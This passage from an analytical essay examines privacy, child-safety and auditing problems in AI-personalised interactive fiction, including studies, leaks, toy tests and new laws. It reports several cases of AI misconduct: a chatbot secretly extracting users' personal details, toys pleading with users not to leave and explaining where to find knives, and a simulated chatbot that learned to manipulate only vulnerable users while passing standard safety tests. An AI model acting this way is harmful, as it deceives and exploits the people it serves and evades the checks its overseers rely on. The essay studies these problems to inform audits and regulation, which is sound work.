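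People's bodies and movements also reveal a lot about them. In *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (Nair, Garrido and colleagues, 2022), 50 people played an innocent-looking escape room in virtual reality. Within minutes, a program had accurately inferred more than 25 facts about them, including height, age and gender. *VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary virtual-reality apps could support similar profiling from movements of the body, eyes, hands and face. A phone serial collects none of this data unless it turns on the camera, so these results are weak evidence of what *Low Water* could infer.

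### Wrong guesses

Language models also make things up about people. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person lacked adequate support in those facts. Across tasks, the rate ranged from 27% on the most concrete to 59% on the most imaginative. Another model judged whether each claim was supported, and a human checker agreed with it on 95% of sampled claims.

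A storytelling system has to invent details, such as the look of an apartment it has never seen. This becomes a problem when the system stores an invented detail as a fact about the reader. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, most models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred attributes per round of conversation, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. The researchers used only two invented people and told the models to preserve what they had stored, so a better-designed memory might do less damage.

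A wrong guess can harm Dana as much as a right one, and she can't correct it if she doesn't know about it. If the system infers that she has been ill, it might soften every plot without telling her, or let a seller of supplements pay to reach her. If it wrongly labels her as gay and a hostile relative sees the record, the relative won't know that the label was based on her enjoying a ferry pilot's jokes.

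### Telling a character more than a form

On a form, people can see what information is wanted and can leave a box blank. In a story, a character called Pell can mention that she hasn't slept since her father died and ask whether Dana, the reader, has ever lost anyone. Answering feels like part of the scene, and ignoring the question may feel rude.

Staab and colleagues built a chatbot and instructed it to secretly find out where each user lived, and their age and sex. The users were language models, because the researchers thought a test on real people would raise serious ethical concerns. Although these simulated users had instructions not to reveal the details, the chatbot got 59.2% of them right across 224 conversations. It played a friendly conversational partner rather than a character in a story.

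Studies of users show that people disclose a lot to AI companions. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), 13 participants shared personal details as the relationship developed, including sexual experiences, finances and medical conditions, while four stayed more reserved. Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 users for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), who found it easier to open up to something that was always available and didn't judge them. But many also held things back because they remembered that a company was involved.

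Fiction can reveal things about a user even when it contains no facts about them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied real chatbot conversations and found many requests for explicit stories, which indirectly revealed users' sexual preferences. Software that searches for personal data did not detect this. It flagged names in the stories but could not distinguish those of real people from invented ones.

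However, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes Character.AI users who adopt personas unlike their real identities. These studies show that people disclose information in role-play, but they don't show that people disclose more there than on a form, because none of them asked people the same questions both ways. A simple experiment could make that comparison, using questions whose true answers the researchers already knew.

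### Bandersnatch and encrypted traffic

The best-known record of story choices comes from *Bandersnatch*, Netflix's interactive *Black Mirror* film. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, used European data-protection law to ask Netflix what data it held on him. According to Vice's *Netflix Has Saved Every Choice You've Ever Made in 'Black Mirror: Bandersnatch'*, he received a list of every choice he had made, still linked to his account long after he finished watching. Netflix said it used combined data to improve this kind of storytelling, but didn't tell him how long it would keep his choices.

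Outsiders could recover the choices too. In *White Mirror*, Mitra, Vairam and colleagues (2019) found that a viewer's browser sent Netflix one kind of message whenever a choice appeared, and a second kind only if the viewer rejected the default option. Encryption hid the contents of these messages but not their distinctive lengths, so anyone watching the connection could work out the viewer's path through the story. The method was 96% accurate in a test of only ten viewing sessions. Mitra and colleagues suggest that the choices could be clues to someone's politics or taste for violence, but they didn't test this.

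Chatbots have a similar weakness because they usually send an answer in small pieces as they write it. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on the size and timing of these encrypted pieces to spot questions about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they estimated that if there were one such conversation for every 10,000 others, an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations on this topic with no false alarms. Three countermeasures each reduced the problem but did not remove it.

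McDonald and Bar Or tested only one topic, with single questions, so their results don't show that a stranger on the same wifi could tell what sort of scene Dana is reading. A serial should be easier to protect than a chatbot because the service could finish each scene before sending it and pad every scene to the same size, though readers would wait longer for the first line.

### AI Dungeon's private stories

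When a company stores private fiction, a security flaw can expose it. In April 2021, a security researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps found that anyone could read *AI Dungeon* players' unpublished adventures, including ones from 2019. The researcher had found the same flaw once before. The *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) analysed 188,000 adventures created over about four days and classed 31.4% as sexually explicit. *2021 API Vulnerability*, published by the game's developer, Latitude, states that, to the company's knowledge, only the researcher exploited the flaw. Latitude admits that it took too long to tell players.

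That same month, Latitude introduced an automatic filter to catch sexual content involving minors. The filter often misfired, and staff read private stories that it flagged. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that if a flag seemed correct, staff might look through the player's other stories. One player told Vice that the game had become a therapeutic way to deal with childhood abuse. Another used it to explore fantasies that his wife didn't share.

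Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* says that OpenAI, which then supplied the company's models, required the manual review, and that some players were banned for passages the AI had written. This is a particular danger with generated fiction because the stored story mixes the reader's words with the system's, and a reviewer may blame the reader for both. Latitude ended manual review in August 2021.

In a second leak, in May 2021, about 100 excerpts from players' stories appeared on the forum 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling data for OpenAI through two other companies. One player may have typed real names and places into an adventure. A reader of *Low Water* would likewise have to trust every supplier that handles the text.

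### Children's photographs

Photographs make a leak more serious because a child can't change their face. With Meta's *StoryKit*, a parent decides whether to use a child's photograph for the hero, but a grandparent or a friend's parent could upload one just as easily.

The picture may also show more than a face, such as a school badge or the view from a bedroom window. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people guess what language models can infer about them, notes that models can now infer personal attributes from images as well as text. The finished book also reveals personal information if it puts a recognisable face beside a first name and the lesson a parent thought the child needed.

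An app could turn the photograph into a drawing on the parent's phone, delete the original and send only the drawing. The hero might look less like the child in later chapters, because the system would have no photograph to check the likeness against. Using a photograph of a toy instead avoids most of the problem.

### What data-protection law requires

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which includes Dana's choices and the system's inferences about her. Jarin and colleagues note that California's privacy law also counts inferences as personal information.

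Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. Netflix told Veale that it needed his choices to perform its contract with him. Veale doubted that this ground covered storing the choices with his account. He thought Netflix should rely either on consent, which he could refuse, or on its legitimate interests, which he could object to. There is a fairly good argument that *Low Water* needs to remember Dana's recent choices, because she signed up for an adaptive serial. The argument is much weaker for keeping those choices after she cancels or using them to train a scorer.

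The rules are stricter for data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions, which a company generally needs explicit consent to use commercially. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these protections also cover data that reveal such facts only indirectly. In 2023 it added that it doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. Taken literally, the rulings could cover many ordinary plot choices, and they don't settle how strong an inference has to be to count. The case for requiring explicit consent is clearest when a system records a guess about Dana's health or writes scenes based on it.

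Dana can also ask for a copy of her data, which European regulators say includes inferences about her. The company's answer has to be intelligible, so it shouldn't just send her the string of numbers that makes up her user model. If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can object to profiling, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop whatever its reasons.

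These rights protect users only if they are enforced. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) notes that Italy's regulator fined Replika, a companion app, over privacy violations, including failures in age verification. Veale got his answers, but he told Vice that other companies had dismissed similar requests from his colleagues or even deleted the colleagues' accounts.

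### What privacy costs the story

Encryption alone can't hide a generated story from the company that generates it. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that *AI Dungeon* now encrypts stories and doesn't moderate private single-player ones, but that it has to decrypt parts of a story so the AI can continue it.

Running everything on the reader's phone would avoid this. Mireshghallah and colleagues call for more research on private, local models. A model small enough for a phone, though, will usually write worse prose and lose track of long plots more easily. As a compromise, the server could write five versions of a scene without any information about Dana, and her phone could select one. The company wouldn't learn which version she read. But every version would have to reach the same plot point, and the next scene couldn't refer to details that appeared in only one of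 them, such as the harbourmaster's gentle voice.

Keeping data about readers for only a short time probably has fewer drawbacks. *Low Water* must store for months the fact that someone cut a page out of the harbour log, but it doesn't need to store how long Dana paused over it. Kirk and colleagues found that memory made a chatbot no more engaging, so readers may not miss much if the system deletes what it has recorded about them. But if it deletes the record that Victor abandoned an episode about a drowned child, it may write another one like it. Auditors would also lose evidence.

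Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022* shows the benefit of deleting old requests to the AI. The intruders had access to requests that were eight months old, which a 30-day limit would have deleted. Latitude has since stopped storing these requests unless users opt in. A service has to actually delete the data, whatever a character promises. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) describes an experiment on chatbots that seem to forget. Researchers told some participants that the chatbot wouldn't retain their conversations, but logged every message for debugging and word counts.

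An editable user model could improve the story, because readers would remove wrong guesses about themselves. But reading the guesses might spoil the story. Once Dana has read that she "replies fastest when a character is in trouble", she will be suspicious of the next character in trouble. The guesses are also sensitive, and someone else could open the page that lists them.

Deleting the label "lives alone" may not change much either, since a scorer can keep using her reply times to choose lonely scenes without it. The company would also have to delete the signals behind the guess, and the story would then fit her less closely. For typed text, this might mean removing only a few revealing messages. Khan and colleagues found that deleting the comments behind a guess weakened it much more than deleting the same number at random, but they warn that people often leave the same clue in several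 places.

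## Children as readers and players

An adult like Dana can read a sponsorship notice, delete a wrong guess or close the app. These protections work less well for children, who find it harder to recognise when they are being sold something, to tell a talking character from a friend, and to stop reading or playing. Suppose the company behind *Low Water* also sells a bedtime serial in which an otter called Moss solves harbour mysteries and answers when the child speaks.

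### Why children are easier to influence

In 2004, a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed the research on advertising and concluded that children under four or five can't consistently tell advertisements from programmes, and that most children under seven or eight don't understand that advertisements are meant to persuade. If a story character called Moss drinks Corran cocoa, a six-year-old will probably take this as a fact about Moss rather than an attempt to sell cocoa.

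Older children know more about advertising, but this knowledge may not protect them. Van Reijmersdal, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2012) studied children aged 7 to 12 who played a computer game built around a brand. Understanding that the game was meant to persuade made no difference to how the children responded to the brand. A sponsored story similarly puts a brand inside something the child is enjoying. But everyone who plays such a game sees the same brand, and there seems to be no research on product placements chosen for each child.

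Most of the evidence on whether children see artificial characters as friends comes from studies of robots. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. At the end of the session, an experimenter put Robovie in a closet while it objected. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend and could be trusted with secrets. More than half of the 15-year-olds held such views, though less strongly than the younger children.

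These children may have been half pretending. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor found that young children with imaginary friends generally know the friends are made up. But an imaginary friend says only what the child imagines, while a company's system would write Moss's lines. It's also unclear how well the result applies to a voice on a phone, since Robovie was physically in the room and the children met it only once.

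Self-control develops slowly. Steinberg and colleagues (2018) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that self-regulation kept improving into the twenties, though their measures were general and did not involve stories. *Screen Time Tantrums* (Hiniker, Suh and colleagues, 2016) looked more directly at how children aged one to five came off screens, using interviews with 27 parents and diaries kept by 28 other families. Stopping went better when the technology ended the session than when a parent did. The study was small and relied on parents' accounts, but it suggests that built-in stopping points, like those proposed for *Low Water*, would help young children too.

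### How many children use AI companions

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews children's media, found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds in the United States had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Congress's auditors (GAO), reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

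*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to look for an AI friend. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

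These figures cover chatbots in general, and some of Gallup's respondents were adults. They don't show how many children use adaptive stories.

### Character.AI replaces chat with Stories

Character.AI's decision to replace open-ended chat with *Stories* for under-18s is the best available case for judging whether a bounded format is safer. The company announced the change in October 2025, after several lawsuits, including one over a teenager's suicide. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, and set November 25 as the deadline for ending their access to open-ended chat. It also introduced age checks.

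The company said it was responding partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats. It wanted to set a precedent by putting teenagers' safety first while still letting them play and create. It described *Stories* as "a guided way to create and explore fiction" in place of open-ended chat (Dataconomy, 2025). The implied argument is that the danger lies mainly in the open conversation, and that a guided format can keep the fiction, which is much of what teenagers enjoy.

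The first half of that argument is plausible. The reviewer in TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* played a ready-made story that moved through fixed plot points, with three options at each. A teenager who can only pick an option can't weaken a safety filter over an hour of typing or confide a secret to a character, and the character can't respond to a typed goodbye by pleading with them to stay.

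Other risks remain:

- If a story has ten choices with three options each, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ routes through it. If the system writes the scenes live, nobody can read them all beforehand.
- Choices still say something about the person making them, although less than typed confessions do.
- A scorer trained on engagement could still favour cliffhangers.
- The cast comes from the same service's characters, so a teenager may already be attached to one of them.

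The second half of the argument depends on whether teenagers accept the substitute. TechRadar's reviewer found the format restrictive and thought the company might need something between free chat and three options. Teenagers who agree could move to a less careful app or lie about their age. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes early questions about how the age checks would work. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, told Nolan that the company also hadn't addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. Jain added that the features behind that dependence remained in place for adults.

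Neither the company nor outside researchers seem to have published any data on what happened next, such as how many teenagers switched to *Stories*, how many left or passed as adults, and whether those who stayed slept better or felt less distressed. The company began removing chat in the United States before doing so elsewhere, so the company or outside researchers could have compared teenagers who had just lost chat with similar ones who still had it.

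Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the company will wind down the platform if no suitable buyer comes forward. It doesn't name the loss of teenage chat as a cause, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence that a safer format can't pay for itself. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court approved bidding rules on November 4 for a sale that could cover substantially all of its assets. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* asks what will happen to millions of users' private conversations, some of which teenagers presumably typed before the ban on teenage chat.

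### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could eventually fill some of these gaps. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and explains that the FTC can use such orders for a broad study without bringing a case against anyone.

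According to *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, a summary by the law firm FKKS, the FTC asked the companies how they make money from users' interactions and process what users type. It also asked how they design and approve characters, test for harm before and after release, limit children's use, inform parents, and use or share personal information from conversations. Nearly all of this information would be useful for judging adaptive stories. For example, if Moss's maker had to answer these questions, it would have to explain whether it earns more when children listen for longer.

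As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings from its companion study. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes another FTC investigation, which is separate from the companion study.

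### Toys that talk and tell stories

Much more information is available about toys, because anyone can buy one and talk to it. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first tested AI toys in 2025, for its annual report on toy safety. FlowingData (2025) quotes the group's findings that safeguards sometimes failed completely and that two toys at times discouraged testers from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues recorded similar pleas when users said goodbye to companion apps, but a toy's intended user may be three years old.

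In 2026, PIRG tested how seven AI toys handled sexual topics and questions about finding dangerous objects around the house. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, so a short test might miss failures that appear in a long bedtime story session.

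Other toys had improved. FoloToy's Kumma bear, which had discussed sex at length in 2025, now cut off such conversations, even in long chats. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Miko 3 robot, which also tells stories, protested less when testers ended a conversation. The Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet also had privacy problems. Both listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and the Ropet took unexpected photographs, even in the mode that its maker says prevents this.

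NBC News tested a plush cat that its seller advertised for "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" from the age of three. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the toy gave graphic accounts of massacres and sexual violence. In January 2026, Common Sense Media found that over a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

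Such tests show what a toy can say but don't measure how often a child will hear it. PIRG's testers were adults looking for failures, and few three-year-olds ask where to find matches. But a toy for that age shouldn't answer such a question even once. Kumma's improvement shows that manufacturers can fix at least some of these failures.

In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (*Byline Times*, November 6), Mortimer (2026) reported that the British government was investigating a plush bunny marketed for toddlers, a different product from Alilo's plastic one. When a member of the campaign group Alliance 4 Children spoke to the plush bunny as a young child would, it gave sexual replies. The seller also offered to clone a parent's voice for the bunny, which could make it even harder for a toddler to treat the toy as a character. Campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot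 toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

Amazon withdrew the bunny, but campaigners said it was back on sale after about 48 hours, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026). Fifty-two MPs and peers then asked the Business Secretary to stop sales of such toys until they are shown to be safe. The government said it was "urgently investigating", but had not announced a result by late November.

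American retailers moved faster. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the plush cat after NBC contacted them. By December 3 Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, Giella reports, and it now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval in advance. The campaign group Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys and that eBay hadn't taken similar steps. The brands Amazon removed included Miko, even though PIRG had noted improvements in its robot, so the removals don't seem to match the test results closely.

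### What California's toy law covers

California's legislature went further with SB 867, which the governor approved on September 10, 2026. The enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans making, selling or exchanging a toy that includes a companion chatbot, offering one to a retailer, or possessing one with intent to sell it. A parent who already owns one can keep it. The ban runs from January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2031. The text gives only the end date, but the start date is the default for ordinary California statutes passed in 2026, and Giella confirms it.

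Two definitions determine which storytelling products the ban covers. A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The word "marketed" matters because many Amazon listings promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age range of 16 to 18, according to Daily Voice. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and sustaining a relationship over repeated use.

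| Version of Moss | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A plush otter that chats and remembers the child | Almost certainly |
| A plush otter that plays recorded stories | No: nothing adapts to the child |
| A plush otter that generates a new story each night, then forgets the child | Unclear: it may not sustain a relationship |
| The same serial in a phone app | No: an app isn't a physical product |

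The third case is the hardest because a manufacturer could argue that a storyteller that does not remember earlier sessions meets no social need, but a child who hears the same voice every night might still feel that they have a relationship with it. The statute also exempts some voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to stir the user's emotions, so a speaker that tells moving stories might not qualify.

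New York's governor signed a similar law on November 24. According to Giella, it covers certain AI toys intended for children aged 12 and under, takes effect on February 22, 2027, and lasts five years.

In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), Reason Foundation objects that the ban would apply regardless of a manufacturer's safeguards and could keep useful products from children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposes blanket bans and prefers parental controls, transparency and rules aimed at documented harms. The improvements in Kumma and Miko 3 support these arguments to some extent. Alilo's second failure weakens them, because the company had said after the first that it was conducting a rigorous review. A temporary ban seems easier to defend than a permanent one while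 there is no agreed test to distinguish toys with effective safeguards from those without, but it would deprive children of a benefit if storytelling toys can help them learn.

### Stories that help children learn

There is decent evidence that conversational agents can help young children understand stories. Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from a person or a conversational agent, with or without questions along the way. Questions improved children's understanding of the story, and the agent's questions worked about as well as the person's. However, the agent asked about a fixed story, so it had little chance to produce anything unsuitable.

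*Mathemyths* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to an adaptive story. Children aged four to eight took turns with a language model to make up a story, and the model worked mathematical terms into the plot. They learned about as much of this vocabulary as children who made up a story with a person. But the study had only 35 children, split between the two groups. A study that small can reliably detect only a difference of nearly one standard deviation, so children could still learn considerably more with a person.

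Neither experiment isolates the effect of personalisation, but Kucirkova, Messer and Sheehy (2014) did so by reading 18 preschool children a book in which only some sections were personalised for each child. The children learned more new words from the personalised sections. The sample was very small, although comparing the same child's learning across both kinds of section makes the result more reliable than comparing separate groups would.

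Calvert, Richards and Kent (2014) gave toddlers an interactive toy for about three months. Some of the toys used the child's name and had the same favourite things as the child. The toddlers then watched a video in which the same character showed how to nest cups. Those with a personalised toy did better at the task than toddlers who hadn't seen the video, but those with an ordinary toy did not clearly do better. Toddlers who had nurtured their personalised toy more also tended to learn more. Attachment may therefore help children learn from these toys, so a safety rule that prevented any attachment to Moss might also remove some of the benefit.

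More interaction isn't always better. Takacs, Swart and Bus (2015) combined 43 studies of technology-enhanced stories, covering 2,147 children. Compared with more traditional ways of hearing a story, the technology improved comprehension by 0.17 standard deviations and expressive vocabulary by 0.20. Animation, music and sound effects helped, but games and clickable extras distracted children, especially those from less stimulating homes. Moss's voice is probably better used to ask about the plot than to invite the child to play.

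Whether such a toy benefits a child also depends on what it replaces. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), Rachel Franz of Fairplay argues that AI toys displace time with other people, which young children need. These trials didn't test for that displacement. If nobody would otherwise read to the child, a good storytelling toy is probably a gain. If it replaces a parent's bedtime story, the child may understand the plot just as well but lose the time with the parent.

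## Why stories that differ for each person are hard to audit

Someone who tests a talking toy can at least buy the same model as everyone else. Film ratings and advertising complaints also depend on a fixed work that everybody can inspect. Examiners watch a film before its release, and their rating holds in every cinema because every audience sees the same scenes. When somebody complains about an advertisement, the regulator and the company can both look at it and argue about what it implies. If Dana complains about a scene in *Low Water*, Victor will not have seen it, the company may not have kept it, and an investigator who opens the app will get a different scene.

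### Counting the versions

A branching story is harder to check than a film, but an examiner can still check all of it. According to LS:N Global's *Netflix launches choose-your-own-adventure shows*, the children's title *Puss in Book* has 13 decision points. If each offers two options and a viewer meets all of them, there are at most $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ paths. The examiner wouldn't need to watch every path, because paths share scenes. If the branches rejoin after every choice, the examiner could watch 26 scenes and miss only the problems that come from how scenes combine.

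An auditor cannot list every version of a generated story. Suppose a model has only two plausible options for each word of a 100-word passage. The passage then has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Most would differ trivially, so this count exaggerates the problem, but nobody can know in advance which differences matter. The reader's typed lines, the user model and every software update add further variation, so an auditor has to sample.

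### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a fraction $p$ of sessions contains some clear fault, such as gore in a story for a reader who asked for none. If sessions are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all miss the fault is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

When one session in 1,000 is faulty, $n$ is about 3,000. Reading that many sessions takes a person 500 hours at ten minutes each, which is expensive, but software can do it easily.

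Now suppose the fault appears at that rate for only 2% of readers. A random session is then faulty with probability $0.02 \times 0.001 = 0.00002$, and the auditor needs about 150,000 sessions. On average, only three of them will be faulty, and the auditor still has to recognise them. If the text-screening software wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions, the auditor will have to pick out the faulty ones from about 1,500 false alarms.

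A clean audit can also miss rare faults. After 3,000 sessions with no faults, an auditor can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below about one in 1,000. If *Low Water* runs 100,000 sessions a night, nearly 100 of them could still be faulty.

The 2% figure comes from the simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to mistreat only the small group of users who rewarded it for doing so. An auditor who tests that group directly needs only 3,000 sessions again, but has to guess the right trait first. In the simulation the trait was being gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, so personas that varied only by age, sex and location could have missed it. Off-the-shelf tests for flattery and toxicity weren't much help either, because the manipulative models often scored no worse on them than before training, and some models trained with extra safety data scored better.

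In *Low Water*, the trait that matters might be replying quickly when a character is in trouble, which a standard list of demographics wouldn't include. Testing combinations of traits soon requires a very large number of sessions. Twenty yes-or-no traits make 190 pairs, so running 3,000 sessions for each pair would take 570,000 sessions.

Random sampling and chosen personas both miss harm that builds up over many mild sessions. Suppose Pell is alone and frightened in half of Dana's episodes, compared with 30% of other readers' episodes. Each episode would pass a review, because lonely detectives are acceptable in a mystery. If three months of these episodes make Dana more withdrawn, the auditor still won't find a faulty session, however many they read. The auditor has to compare Dana's whole history with another reader's.

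### Simulated users

Most outside auditors have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but can't see inside the system. They often rely on simulated users, which are accounts or personas they run to see what a system shows a certain kind of person.

The closest example to stories is *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), which put nine personas through 25 scenarios on the companion app Replika and then repeated the procedure on Character.AI. On Character.AI, 35.7% of responses counted as harmful, but that rate depends on which characters the personas talked to. The researchers chose two neutral romantic companions and avoided characters like "Toxic Girlfriend" that could have raised it. An auditor of *Low Water* would have to make a similar choice between ghost stories and gentle puzzles, and no choice would represent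 the whole service.

Researchers have used simulated users to audit recommendation feeds for longer, and their experience is not encouraging. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes about nine person-months spent trying to repeat earlier audits of the app's video feed. One earlier team's published code was incomplete, and another's link did not work. TikTok had also changed its pages, added livestreams and more advertisements, and become better at spotting bots. It banned five of the researchers' bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

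Mosnar and colleagues also did not reproduce the earlier audits' main finding, that following a creator shaped the feed most. They found that watching a video had the largest effect. They could not tell whether TikTok had changed or the earlier methods were flawed, and their own conclusions changed when they used a different measure of similarity.

Personalisation is hard to audit partly because feeds vary even between accounts with the same setup. Hashtags in the feeds of such control accounts overlapped by only 11% on average, with a range from 2% to 28%. Auditors have to distinguish any effect of personalisation from this variation. A system that writes new text every time will probably vary even more, because two readers will almost never see an identical passage.

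Mosnar and colleagues also asked TikTok for the data it held on their bots. The watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing, so the recommender may not have used the actions that the audit was testing. An auditor of *Low Water* could make the same check by requesting each simulated reader's user model. If the system hasn't classified Dana's double as a lonely shift worker, the audit isn't testing how it treats lonely shift workers.

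### AI agents as simulated users

Older audit bots followed scripts, such as watching every video with a certain hashtag to the end. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the scripts with a language model that read each post and decided how a given persona would react. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around the 2024 American election.

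The researchers gave each of 14 personas 80 accounts, all following the same instructions, and split each persona's accounts into four groups of 20. One group was the baseline, and each of the others differed from it in one signal visible to X (apparent age, gender or location). Any consistent difference between groups should therefore come from how X responded to these signals, not from how the accounts behaved.

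Averaged over all personas, the signals seemed to do almost nothing. Two of 18 effects were significant before correcting for the number of tests, and neither was afterwards. But when Morosini and colleagues let the effects differ by persona, the effects varied more than chance should produce for all six kinds of content they measured. The same change of signal increased a kind of content for some personas and reduced it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Of 252 individual effects, 26 were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. With only 20 accounts in each group, we can't tell which of the 26 are real.

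They also compared X's personalised feed with its chronological one, which every account could open. The personalised feed contained 80% more toxic posts for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning ones. An average increase of 39% would have described neither group well.

This is the best available model for auditing adaptive stories from outside, but it would be harder to apply to them than to X. X ranks finished posts, so an auditor can recognise the same post in two feeds. Every passage of *Low Water* is new, so an auditor has to classify the passages before comparing them. The serial also has no chronological feed to use as a baseline. Finally, the X accounts were all new, while the main worry about a serial is what it does after months of use by the same reader.

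A language model may also be a poor stand-in for a reader. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers also ran into different failures from real ones, and they matched speakers of African American and Indian English least well.

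Morosini and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need lifelike users, only consistent ones that are realistic enough to trigger personalisation. That seems right for testing whether a system treats two accounts differently, but it doesn't work for estimating how often real readers come to harm. An auditor would learn little about harm from a simulated Dana who is pleased with every episode and never lies awake afterwards.

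### Real readers as auditors and donors

Real users can solve the problem of guessing the right trait, because they bring traits that no auditor thought of. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that 45 ordinary users tried for three weeks to look for harmful biases in an image generator, partly by comparing outputs side by side. In an earlier pilot, people found more when they tested places they had lived in or jobs they knew, although most didn't think of doing so until the researchers suggested it. Someone who works nights and lives alone might similarly notice how *Low Water* used its empty offices, if she could compare her version with another reader's.

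AI can make such volunteers more productive. In an experiment reported in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave. Their average success rate was 4.0% alone and 14.2% with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The suggestions also influenced what participants tried next, and participants often accepted the agents' assessments with little change. Volunteers may well miss the same failures that the agents miss.

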